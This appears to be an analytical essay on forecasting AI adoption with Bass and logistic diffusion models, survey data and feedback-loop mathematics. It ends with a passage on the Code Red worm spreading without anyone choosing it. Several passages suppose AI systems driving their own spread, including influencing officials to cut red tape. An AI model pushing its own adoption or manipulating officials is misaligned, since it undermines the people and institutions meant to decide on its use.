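# Forecasting the spread of AI systems that can drive their own adoption

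## How diffusion models work and what they assume

A diffusion model is a mathematical description of how a new technology spreads through a population. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have fitted such models to hybrid corn, diesel locomotives, colour televisions, mobile phones and many other products. Forecasters use them to estimate how many people or firms will use a technology in a given year, when growth will be fastest and at what level it will stop.

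In nearly all of these models the technology is passive. People design better tractors, for example, persuade farmers to buy them and raise the money for the next factory, and the modeller either describes that behaviour or takes its results as given. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write software, hold conversations and carry out office tasks, so they may be able to do part of that work. Adoption is self-driven when a system's own outputs or actions help to cause it, whether or not the system aims to spread. The debate over whether AI is a "normal technology" is partly about how much self-driven adoption matters, which also affects whether an ordinary adoption curve is a sound basis for an AI forecast. Several effects that look peculiar to AI have been in the diffusion literature for decades, so judging this requires checking what the ordinary models already include.

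### From invention to diffusion

Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion are separate events that can happen years apart, as the history of hybrid corn shows. Invention is the making of something new. Plant breeders had the double cross, the method behind modern hybrid corn, by 1918. Innovation is the first commercial use, which hybrid corn reached on a substantial scale only in the early 1930s. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to start using the technology, such as an Iowa farmer's decision to plant hybrid seed. Diffusion is the technology's spread through the whole population, including the changes in work and organisation needed to use it. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that farmers in parts of Iowa had 10 percent of their corn land under hybrids by 1936, and that the share was close to 100 percent across most of the Corn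 Belt by 1959.

Starting to use a technology is also different from using it heavily. Almost no farmer in the Iowa data planted a whole crop of hybrids on the first try. The economist Edwin Mansfield found the same lag in a random sample of 30 railroads switching to diesel engines. *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (Metcalfe, 2005) reports that more than 70 percent of them took over eight years to complete the change and 10 percent took more than 14. Intensity of use, meaning how much adopters use a technology, can therefore trail adoption by years, so a curve of first-time users will rise well before a curve of work done.

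### Three explanations of the S-curve

The cumulative number of users of a new technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Hall and Khan (2003) point out in *Adoption of New Technology* that adopters rarely go back to the old method, and if they don't, almost any set of adoption dates with a single peak produces an S-curve. The harder question is why people who could all adopt on the first day spread their decisions over years.

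One answer is that news and confidence travel slowly. Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), sorted adopters by timing into innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards, with the later groups following the earlier ones. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested a simple model of imitation on 12 innovations in four industries. The usual reasoning behind it is that of an epidemic. Let P be the share of firms that have adopted. If firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting pairs an adopter with a non-adopter is proportional to P(1 − P). If a constant n captures how readily such meetings convert the non-adopter, then

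dP/dt = nP(1 − P).

Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to spread the word, fastest when P is one half, and slow at the end because few firms remain to convert. The solution is the logistic curve, the simplest of the S-curves. In the industries Mansfield studied, it took 5 to 10 years on average before half the firms had begun using an important innovation. His was the founding study of contagion, but its second finding is a little at odds with the epidemic explanation. Metcalfe reports that profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed between innovations.

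In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to adoption in American states and crop-reporting districts and summarized each curve by its starting date, slope and ceiling. All three depended at least partly on profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the largest markets, so parts of Alabama and Georgia reached 10 percent adoption only after 1948. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by roughly 15 to 20 percent everywhere, which meant many more extra bushels on good land, and farmers there switched faster. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, where hybrids were often unprofitable, adoption levelled off at about 30 to 60 percent. Rural sociologists objected that Griliches had ignored how farmers talk to and trust one another. He replied that such factors may well determine which individual adopts first but vary too little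 between regions to explain the regional pattern.

Griliches did not model why an individual farmer waited. The economic historian Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out a threshold model that fills the gap without assuming any ignorance at all. Suppose a reaping machine pays for itself only on farms above some break-even acreage c. If F(c) is the share of farms smaller than c, the share that should own a reaper is

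D = 1 − F(c).

Every farmer knows about the machine and chooses the cheapest option. The machine spreads because the break-even farm size, c, falls as reapers improve or become cheaper relative to labour, which makes them worthwhile for smaller farms. David shows that if farm sizes follow a lopsided distribution called the log-logistic, and c falls at a constant percentage rate λ, then D traces the same logistic curve as in the epidemic model. Its slope is γλ, where γ measures how tightly farm sizes bunch together. With γ = 2 and c falling at 10 percent a year, D takes about 22 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. If c falls twice as fast, it takes about 11 years.

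The last explanation is that adopters must buy, build or learn other things to use a new technology. Hybrid corn needed more fertiliser, water and weed control than the old varieties, and a farmer who switched entirely needed cash or credit to buy new seed after a failed harvest. Factory owners had to rearrange whole plants before electric motors paid off. Such requirements slow diffusion even after the technology works. They become easier to meet over time, because early adopters help sustain a supply of trained workers and compatible equipment that later adopters can use. This gives the curve its slow start and steep middle.

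Most of these costs come at the start and cannot be recovered, while the benefits arrive over years. Hall and Khan stress that the choice is therefore between adopting now and adopting later, and that uncertainty makes waiting valuable even when adoption already looks profitable. They cite Susan Helper's 1995 study of American car-parts makers. It found that even when firms stood to gain significantly from computer-controlled machine tools, those without stable customers to pay back the investment bought them less than half the time.

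Since different mechanisms can produce the same curve, a good fit is no evidence of which one is at work. Geroski (2000), in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, treats the epidemic model and models of differing adopters as the main rivals, and the shape of the data rarely shows which is right. The difference matters for AI because a system could speed its own adoption in a different way under each mechanism. A system that informs or persuades people would speed up contagion. One that helps make AI better or cheaper would lower adoption thresholds, and one that does installation work would shorten the wait for complementary investment.

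### The Bass equation

The standard equation for an adoption curve comes from the marketing researcher Frank Bass. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, started from the premise that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. If N is the number of adopters so far, then

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N).

The left side is the number of new adopters per year. M is the number of people who will ever adopt, so M − N is the number who have yet to adopt. The other bracket is the chance per year that one of these remaining people adopts, and it has two parts. The rate of independent adoption, p, stays the same however many others have adopted. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) describes it as outside influence, such as advertising and mass media. The strength of imitation, q, represents word of mouth and peer pressure,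 and is multiplied by N/M, the share who have already adopted. If p is zero, the equation becomes Mansfield's epidemic model, which needs a first adopter to start it. There is no S-curve if q is zero, because new adoptions decline from the first day.

The equation has an exact solution, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models:

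N(t) = M(1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

New adoption peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), provided q is larger than p.

Across earlier products, mostly consumer durables, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. With those values and a market of one million people, adoption starts at 30,000 people a year, or 3 percent of the market. Once 200,000 people have adopted, each remaining person's yearly chance of adopting is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2, or 10.6 percent. With 800,000 people left, that gives about 85,000 adoptions a year. The rate peaks at about 111,000 a year after 6.2 years, when 46 percent of the market has adopted, and adoption reaches 90 percent of the market after 11.8 years. Within the first two years, imitation begins to add more adopters per year than independent adoption does, and only about a fifth of all eventual adopters adopt independently.

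Changing the parameters shows what each one does to a forecast:

| Parameters | Years to 10% of M | Years to peak of new adoption | Years to 90% of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 (baseline) | 2.3 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| p doubled to 0.06 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| q doubled to 0.76 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Doubling p mainly makes adoption start earlier. Doubling q brings the peak forward about as much as doubling p does, but it also speeds up adoption after the peak, so two forecasts with the same peak date can differ by almost three years on when the market fills. Doubling M makes the curve taller without changing any of these dates, which is one reason M is hard to estimate from early data.

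The Bass model is simple, but it gave good predictions of the size and timing of peak sales when Bass tested it on eleven consumer durables. *Diffusion of New Products* (Mahajan, Muller and Bass, 1995) calls the pattern an empirical generalisation that recurs across many products and countries. This record is the reason to start from a Bass curve when forecasting AI adoption, though a typical value of q, the imitation coefficient, for household appliances is weak evidence about its value for software that people can open in a browser.

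### The assumptions that AI may strain

Four assumptions in the basic model matter most for AI:

1. The parameters p, q and M do not depend on anything the technology itself does.
2. A person or an organisation decides each adoption.
3. If the product gets better, the improvement comes from outside the model.
4. Supply does not limit spread: everyone who decides to adopt can do so.

The basic diffusion model also assumes that each adopter adopts once and never leaves, and that everyone influences everyone else equally. Researchers dropped these assumptions long ago. Some versions subtract the users who quit each year, and others place adopters in networks where they see only their neighbours. Some estimation methods also let p, q and M change from one period to the next. A finding that AI users quit, or that a fitted q has changed since last year, is therefore a reason to use a better diffusion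 model, but is far from enough to show that diffusion models have failed.

Researchers were already adding prices and advertising to the equation by the 1980s. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, later proposed a generalised model that includes both and has the original as a special case. In the version that Langrené and colleagues give, a factor x(t), which depends on percentage changes in price and other variables, multiplies the whole right-hand side. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, x is a constant, and the result is an ordinary Bass curve with larger values of p and q. A baseline fitted to a product whose price fell steadily therefore already includes the effect of that fall. For AI, falling prices and rising quality would move adoption away from the baseline only if the pace of improvement changed.

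In 1987, John Norton and Bass introduced a model of successive product generations, in which each new generation takes users from the previous one and also attracts people who had never bought before. The release of a stronger AI model every few months fits this framework fairly well. Later versions add competition between brands, and others let p and q differ between countries.

A further extension adds network effects, which a technology has when it becomes more valuable to each user as the number of users grows. This can happen directly, as with the telephone, or because more users attract more complementary products, as with disc players and discs. Hall and Khan describe a study of American banks in the 1970s in which banks with more branches installed cash machines sooner, since a larger network of machines was worth more to their customers. Earlier technologies therefore also had growth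 that fed on earlier growth, and the q term is already a simple feedback loop of this kind.

Economists have also built models that explain quality and supply instead of taking them as given. Griliches sought to explain the arrival of seed companies in a region, although he found that seed supply rarely limited adoption after the first few years. Metcalfe argues that the capacity to supply an innovation affects the pace of diffusion as much as demand does, unless suppliers can expand without limit. He adds that diffusion changes the costs and profits that drive it. A rising ceiling on adoption can then produce one S-curve on top of another.

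In a model that David wrote with Trond Olsen in 1984, adoption leads to further adoption because the makers of a machine gain experience as they sell more, which lowers the cost and attracts the next group of buyers. Faster improvement does not always mean faster adoption, however, because buyers who expect it may wait. In the model, a firm should buy when the yearly benefit B reaches rk − dk/dt, where k is the price of the machine and r is the interest rate. Suppose the machine costs $100,000 and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the price is stable, a benefit of $5,000 a year justifies buying. If the price is falling by $20,000 a year, the benefit has to reach $25,000, and a firm that expects less should wait. The calculation applies to purchases that are expensive and hard to reverse, so it matters a good deal for a company rebuilding its operations around one year's AI models and much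 less for a monthly subscription.

Earlier work has already relaxed the third and fourth assumptions, along with the part of the first that concerns prices and the number of other users. In all of this work, the causes still act through people. Sellers cut prices, engineers learn from experience, and neighbours recommend what they have bought. The agents in "agent-based" diffusion models, which simulate each adopter separately, are simulated people or firms, not AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Zeng and colleagues did put language models inside a Bass model, as a thought experiment, but used them to play the human adopters, and the product those adopters discussed took no action of its own.

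## Choosing whose adoption to count and fitting a baseline

The N in a Bass curve is a number of adopters, so a forecaster has to decide who or what counts as an adopter of AI before fitting the curve. A forecaster could count at least five things: people who have tried AI, people who use it regularly, the hours they spend on it, firms that use it in their operations, and tasks that people have handed over to it. Hours and tasks measure intensity of use rather than adoption, but an S-curve can describe them too.

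### Five ways to count

Companies' own user counts are the largest adoption figures and the least informative. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026). Alphabet counts monthly users, and PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion. Many people use both products, so adding the two figures would count them twice, and neither figure shows what people do with the products. OpenAI's agent products, which people use to delegate whole pieces of work, have far fewer users. The Chinese outlet 三易生活, in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), put the number at just over 35 million a week, about 3 percent of OpenAI's total.

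Surveys separate the five counts better. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Its charts of the results include *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* and *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. The consultant Kent Applied charts the answers up to early October 2026 in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common work tasks.

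| Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use a chatbot | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults who use one daily | 24% | Pew Research Center |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers who say AI now does a task once given to a colleague or contractor | 20% | Epoch AI |

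Even the figures in a single row of this table depend heavily on who ran the poll. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50 percent of US adults had used an AI service in the past week in March, and SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found 65 percent in May. It would be odd for more people to have used AI in the past week than ever use a chatbot, so much of the gap probably comes from wording, samples and the list of products. Frequent use is just as hard to measure. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, but Pew had already found 24 percent using chatbots daily in February. The growth within one series is informative, but a forecaster who joined the two series would conclude that daily use had fallen. Edelman's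 six-day series can't be continued into October, because that wave of the same polling, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), changed the top answer to "5 or more days".

Estimates for firms vary even more. The Census Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services, and 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau then broadened the question to any business function, and measured adoption jumped to about 18 percent with no change in what firms were doing. On the new question, adoption rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026. Yet Yotzov and colleagues found 69 percent of firms using AI, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for it by September 2026.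 The FRED Blog figure appears to come from customers of the payments company Ramp, which are not a random sample of American firms.

Firm size accounts for some of this. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts the Census data by number of employees and finds 40.7 percent adoption among firms with 250 or more staff, against 23.8 percent among those with 20 to 49. Most firms are small, so a count of firms gives little weight to large employers. The newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, points out that when managers impose a tool on their staff, the managers are the real adopters. One such decision can add thousands of users in a day, which a model of individuals persuading one another would badly misrepresent.

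AI use looks smallest when measured in hours. A widely quoted survey from August 2024 found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The executives' later average of 1.5 hours a week is a little under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. That doesn't establish that the share has risen, because the figure covers senior executives in four countries rather than all American workers. But more than two thirds of those executives use AI regularly, so there is still a gap between how many people use AI and how many hours they use it. Hours are also becoming a worse measure, because a person may spend two minutes giving an agent a job that takes all afternoon, and a survey of human working time would record only the two minutes.

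Counting handed-over tasks avoids that problem and comes closest to what a forecaster of economic effects needs. Epoch AI found that AI does most or all of the work for 10 percent of workers who design software, and for under 7 percent of those doing each of the other nine tasks. Workers reported saving time in 37 percent of cases when AI did part of a task and in 53 percent when it did most or all of it, though the difference may arise because people hand over the tasks AI is good at. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Handing over work appears to be less common outside the workplace. In Census data from June 2025, summarised in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57 percent of adults reported AI use in their household, but only 4.5 percent had used it instead of hiring someone.

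### Whose adoption matters

A forecaster also has to choose whose adoption to count. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, argues that three groups of adopters matter most: the AI laboratories, government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. It starts with the laboratories, which it says face little regulation, are very good at using AI and already use their own models, so the usual obstacles to diffusion hardly apply to them. It argues that if AI speeds up their research enough, they will have far more capable systems, which could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. As evidence on the other two groups, the essay cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US Defense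 Department contracts with four AI companies.

The essay claims more generally that the boldest adopters determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals have been slow to buy complicated tools for predicting sepsis because each purchase requires meetings, integration work and training. By contrast, in one study the essay cites, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

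The essay is a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known case for slow diffusion. They hold that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so faster progress in the laboratory has little effect until hospitals, courts and factories change too. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, reaches a similar view from inside the industry. He thinks AI is already becoming as basic as electricity for knowledge work, which he estimates is about half of the American economy, but has barely touched food, transport or family life. He describes the present as the first half decade of a 50-year process. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in August 2026 that the economy has "so much inertia" and that the industry had been too ambitious on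 timelines. The admission goes against his commercial interest, but it could also reassure people who fear for their jobs.

Both camps could be right, because they are largely forecasting different quantities. Jobs, productivity and market size depend on use across the whole economy, while the pace of AI progress depends much more on a few laboratories. A Bass curve is useless for those laboratories because they have all already adopted AI (N equals M). Forecasts for them can only cover how intensively they use AI and how much it helps. The key-actors argument is therefore best read as a claim that use inside the laboratories could change p, q and M for everybody else. Detecting such a feedback loop would require a baseline for the general population.

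### A baseline curve and its missing ceiling

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) found only a few quantitative diffusion studies of AI, and the ones it lists don't forecast users in the general population. One is a Bass model of AI patents, and another is a study of one American higher education institution, where AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks.

The largest study on their list tested epidemic models on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The researchers identified adopters from the text of company websites and mapped connections from the links between sites. Firms were more likely to have adopted AI if they were in regions and industries that produce AI knowledge, had direct contact with expert sources, or were well placed in the network. Contagion would produce this pattern, but so would firms suited to AI clustering together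 for other reasons. The adopters also formed a fairly closed group. If that is typical, q fitted to early corporate adopters will overstate how quickly AI reaches the rest.

Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) gives the share of US adults using ChatGPT in four successive years, which is enough to fit a rough curve for individuals. Four points are too few to estimate three parameters reliably, so we set p to zero, which turns the Bass curve into a logistic one, and try two values of M: 60 percent of adults and 100 percent. If we treat the surveys as a year apart, the best-fitting curves are as follows.

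| Year | Pew survey | Curve with M = 60% | Curve with M = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| 2024 | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| 2025 | 34% | 34% | 33% |
| 2026 | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| 2027 | | 50% | 55% |
| 2028 | | 54% | 66% |
| 2030 | | 58% | 82% |

Both curves pass within two points of every survey result, and Pew's change of wording in 2026 could easily have shifted the answer by that much. By 2030 the curves are 24 points apart. The choice of ceiling also affects q, which is 0.64 with the lower ceiling and 0.45 with the higher one. Both values exceed the 0.38 typical of earlier products, but how far AI seems to exceed it depends on the assumed ceiling, M, which can't be checked against the data.

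The reason is visible in the equation. With p at zero, dividing both sides by N gives

(dN/dt)/N = q(1 − N/M).

The left side is the growth rate, which falls in a straight line as N rises and reaches zero at M. Early data cover only a short stretch of that line, so a small error in its slope changes the estimate of M a lot. In the Pew series, ChatGPT use grew by 28 percent, then 48 percent, then 29 percent, which is far from a straight line. The estimate of M becomes more reliable once growth has clearly slowed, but by then most of the forecast growth has already happened.

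Among adults under 30, use rose from 33 to 43 to 58 percent and then only to 61 percent in 2026, so this group appears to be approaching its limit. Among those aged 65 and over, it nearly doubled in the last year, from 10 to 19 percent. A national ceiling of 60 percent would require today's older adults to stay well behind or the young to stop roughly where they are. Either could happen, but one flat year, measured with a new question, is weak evidence for such a ceiling.

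Apparent slowdowns have already misled people who watch these numbers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. By late February 2026 it had 900 million, CTV News reports. Growth had slowed from about 50 million new users a month to just over 20 million. A logistic curve fits those four counts closely and levels off at about 1 billion. OpenAI passed 1 billion that summer, later than it had expected, which would have seemed to confirm the forecast. By the end of September it was reporting 1.2 billion, about 200 million above the curve's limit. Some of that increase may reflect a change in definition, since OpenAI described the figure as its "collective" weekly users.

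Similarly, in September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart showing AI adoption falling among large American companies. Willison's updated chart can't extend that series because the Census question changed, but under the new question, adoption by large companies rose steadily through 2026.

M may not be fixed. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, a technology grows logistically towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. Their variable is a technology's performance, output or demand rather than its number of users, but the same idea can apply to users. An agent that can do a company's bookkeeping has more potential users than a chatbot that only answers questions. For a baseline, keeping both ceilings as a range and refitting every year is therefore safer than relying on whichever fits best today.

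### Ordinary reasons for a fast start

AI reached its first few hundred million users unusually quickly, largely for ordinary reasons. People already had phones, computers and internet connections, so they needed no new equipment, and OpenAI could add users without shipping anything. Most users also paid nothing. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted a little over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in 18. People who can try a product and stop using it without losing money have little reason to wait, and waiting is a large part of why adoption along an S-curve is slow.

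The third reason is the falling cost of running AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, roughly four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question; less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by 66 percent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter after two years.

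Other estimates of the annual price decline range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance, according to earlier work cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Commenters on Roodman and Bye's post raised two fair objections. Investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may be subsidy. And the cost of a benchmark answer leaves out the cost of retries, checking and having a person approve the result before anyone uses it.

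Cheaper computation made the free tiers affordable, but it can't be what sets the pace of adoption in most firms. In Paul David's threshold model, a reaper pays for itself only on farms above a break-even size, and adoption takes 2 ln 9 / (γλ) to go from 10 to 90 percent, where λ is the rate at which that threshold falls. With γ = 2, as in the earlier example, and a threshold falling 13-fold a year (λ = ln 13, or about 2.6), AI would go from 10 to 90 percent of firms in about ten months. But American businesses took three years to go from 3.7 to 24.6 percent, and part of that rise came from a broader survey question.

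People who argue that AI is spreading abnormally fast usually compare it with the personal computer. In the United States, generative AI reached 40 percent of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas PCs reached 20 percent within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology and how expensive PCs were. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that hours of AI use will rise quickly.

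The reply is reasonable about importance, but it doesn't address cost, which is the stronger point for a forecaster. Buying a PC in the early 1980s was an investment decision, while opening ChatGPT in 2023 was more like visiting a website. A fairer comparison would be with other free services available on devices people already owned. Facebook took more than eight years, from February 2004 to October 2012, to reach a billion monthly users. OpenAI passed a billion less than four years after launching ChatGPT, according to CTV News. Far fewer people had smartphones when Facebook was growing, so even this comparison somewhat favors AI.

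The speed of adoption is weak evidence about its cause, because different values in the Bass equation can produce the same speed. With M set to all US adults, the values typical of earlier products, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, give 9 percent adoption after two years and 15 percent after three. PCs spread slightly faster than that, and AI spread far faster. Raising either p to 0.18 or q to 1.85, while leaving the other unchanged, gives AI's 40 percent in two years. We would expect a high p for a free and heavily publicised product that runs on equipment people already have. A q of 1.85 would mean that existing users draw in new ones almost five times as strongly as usual, perhaps through word of mouth and perhaps through something the AI systems do themselves.

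The two versions diverge later. By February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, the high-p curve reaches 62 percent of adults and the high-q curve 88 percent. Pew found 49 percent that month and SSRS found 65 percent in May. These results weakly favor the mundane version, though strong imitation combined with a low ceiling would fit them too. A fast start is good evidence that AI met few of the barriers that slowed tractors and PCs. But a free website with no power to drive its own adoption could have started just as fast, so the fast start is almost no evidence about whether AI has that power.

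## Deciding what would count as the model failing

A forecaster can fit a Bass curve to almost any adoption series after the fact, by raising q when growth is faster than expected and raising M when growth continues past the old ceiling. The forecaster therefore has to decide what would count as failure before seeing the data. AI could depart from the baseline in three ways, some much more serious for the model than others. Adoption could follow the same kind of curve with larger parameters, the parameters could rise because adoption rises, or AI could spread without anybody deciding to adopt it.

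### The same curve, only faster

Doubling q in the baseline example, from 0.38 to 0.76, cuts the time to reach 90 percent of the market from 11.8 years to 6.9. A school system or union that had planned for the slower curve would be in trouble, but this would not count as the model failing, because only the estimate of q was wrong. The faster curve is still an S-curve with fixed parameters, so refitting the model corrects the forecast.

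Much of the popular evidence that AI is spreading abnormally is of this kind, if it is evidence at all. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) criticizes a widely shared chart of how quickly apps gained users, on which ChatGPT reached 100 million in about two months. Some of the other apps were social networks, which are of little use until other people join. Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to have changed how they work.

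Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point is that deploying a capability is different from its diffusion. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment removes one source of delay and has probably made diffusion slightly faster. In the Bass equation, that would mean a somewhat larger p or q.

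### Feedback from adoption to the parameters

A feedback loop does more damage, because the parameters no longer stay where the forecaster left them. Representing one takes two additions to the Bass equation. Let C be capability, meaning how much useful work AI systems can do, on whatever index the forecaster prefers. The parameters become functions of C:

dN/dt = (p(C) + q(C)N/M(C))(M(C) − N).

Capability in turn depends on adoption:

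dC/dt = a + bN.

Here a is the yearly progress that would happen even if nobody used AI, and b is the extra yearly progress each user causes, for instance by paying for computing power or supplying data. A better system might raise p by attracting people who have heard no recommendation, raise q by giving its users more to recommend, or raise M by doing jobs for people who had no use for a chatbot.

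The loop exists only if adoption raises capability and capability raises the parameters. If b is zero, capability still grows and p, q and M may still rise, but adoption causes none of it, and the result is an ordinary Bass model with parameters that change over time. A q that rises every year therefore doesn't prove feedback, and a forecaster needs separate evidence for each of the two effects.

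A loop can also have almost no visible effect at first. Suppose capability responds immediately to adoption, and q rises steadily from 0.38 when nobody has adopted to 0.76 when everybody has. With p at 0.03 and M fixed, the curves compare as follows.

| Strength of imitation | Years to 10% of M | Years to 50% of M | Years to 90% of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.38 throughout | 2.3 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| q = 0.76 throughout | 1.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
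| q rises from 0.38 to 0.76 with adoption | 2.2 | 5.8 | 8.9 |

Over the first tenth of the market, the curve with feedback is about two weeks ahead of the baseline, a gap no survey could detect. By 90 percent adoption, it is almost three years ahead. A standard curve would fit the early data well even if feedback were present, so a good early fit does little to rule feedback out.

The link from adoption to capability can also slow progress. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Systems can then improve only as fast as people put them to use, as happened with self-driving cars. In the extended equation, this means a is small and bN supplies most of the progress, so slow adoption holds capability back, which slows adoption further. If a is large, laboratories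 can make rapid progress without wide use, and bN adds to it. The same value of b can therefore be consistent with acceleration or delay, depending on how much a laboratory can achieve on its own.

### Loop gain

Loop gain, the usual measure of a loop's strength, is the further increase that one unit of increase produces after one trip round the loop. At a gain of 0.5, an initial increase of 100 users leads to 50 more, who lead to 25 more, and the total approaches 200. For any gain g below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g) times the initial increase. At a gain of 1, each round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 each round adds more. In both cases, growth continues until it reaches some limit, such as the number of people or the supply of chips.

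Ceilings of 60 and 100 percent of US adults both fit the Pew data on ChatGPT. Suppose the ceiling would be 60 percent without feedback, but each new user improves AI enough to raise it by 0.4 of a user. Adoption would then meet the rising ceiling and stop at 60/(1 − 0.4), or 100 percent, so a gain of 0.4 would be enough to turn the low forecast into the high one. A gain of 0.1 would raise the ceiling only to about 67 percent, and disagreements between pollsters would hide the increase.

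The gain of a loop is the product of its links. If 10 percent more use raises capability by 4 percent, and 10 percent more capability raises use by 5 percent, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the loop turns an initial increase of 100 into 125. One weak link can make the whole loop weak, even if the others are strong. The gains of separate loops that start and end at adoption add together. Four loops with gains of 0.3 would each level off on their own, but together they would have a gain of 1.2 and growth would not level off. Adding the gains overstates the total if two loops share a step, for example if both work by improving the same model.

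Small errors in estimating the gain matter a great deal when it is near 1. A gain of 0.8 multiplies the push by 5, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. The gain can also change as a loop runs. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to their own development while friction builds up, because a larger share of the work is lost or repeated as a laboratory adds agents and computing power. It predicts a trend closer to a straight line than to an exponential. A gain below 1 would produce that pattern if people kept supplying a steady push from outside, since each year's push would yield the same multiplied result. The line would be steeper than it was without the loop.

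Loop gain doesn't measure time, so forecasting a date also requires knowing how long one trip round the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that speeds up AI research, calls this the generation time. With a gain of 2 and a one-year trip, the yearly addition only doubles each year. With a gain of 1.1 and a one-week trip, the weekly addition after a year is about 142 times the original push. The study also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date. For growth to head towards infinity at a fixed date, the generation time must shrink rapidly towards zero. Loops that run through adoption can't easily become that quick, because firms set budgets yearly and data centres take time to build. A loop inside a laboratory's software has fewer such delays. Its strength depends on the returns to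 research effort, r, which can't be used in place of loop gain.

Any loop that has been running since ChatGPT's launch has already affected the data behind the baseline, so adding its full effect to the curve fitted to those data would count it twice. Forecasters should worry more about a loop that is getting stronger or has yet to start.

### Spread without a decision

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread without anyone choosing to adopt them. In July 2001, the Code Red worm attacked web servers running Microsoft software. David Moore, Colleen Shannon and Jeffery Brown, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Most of the owners presumably didn't know their computers were infected.

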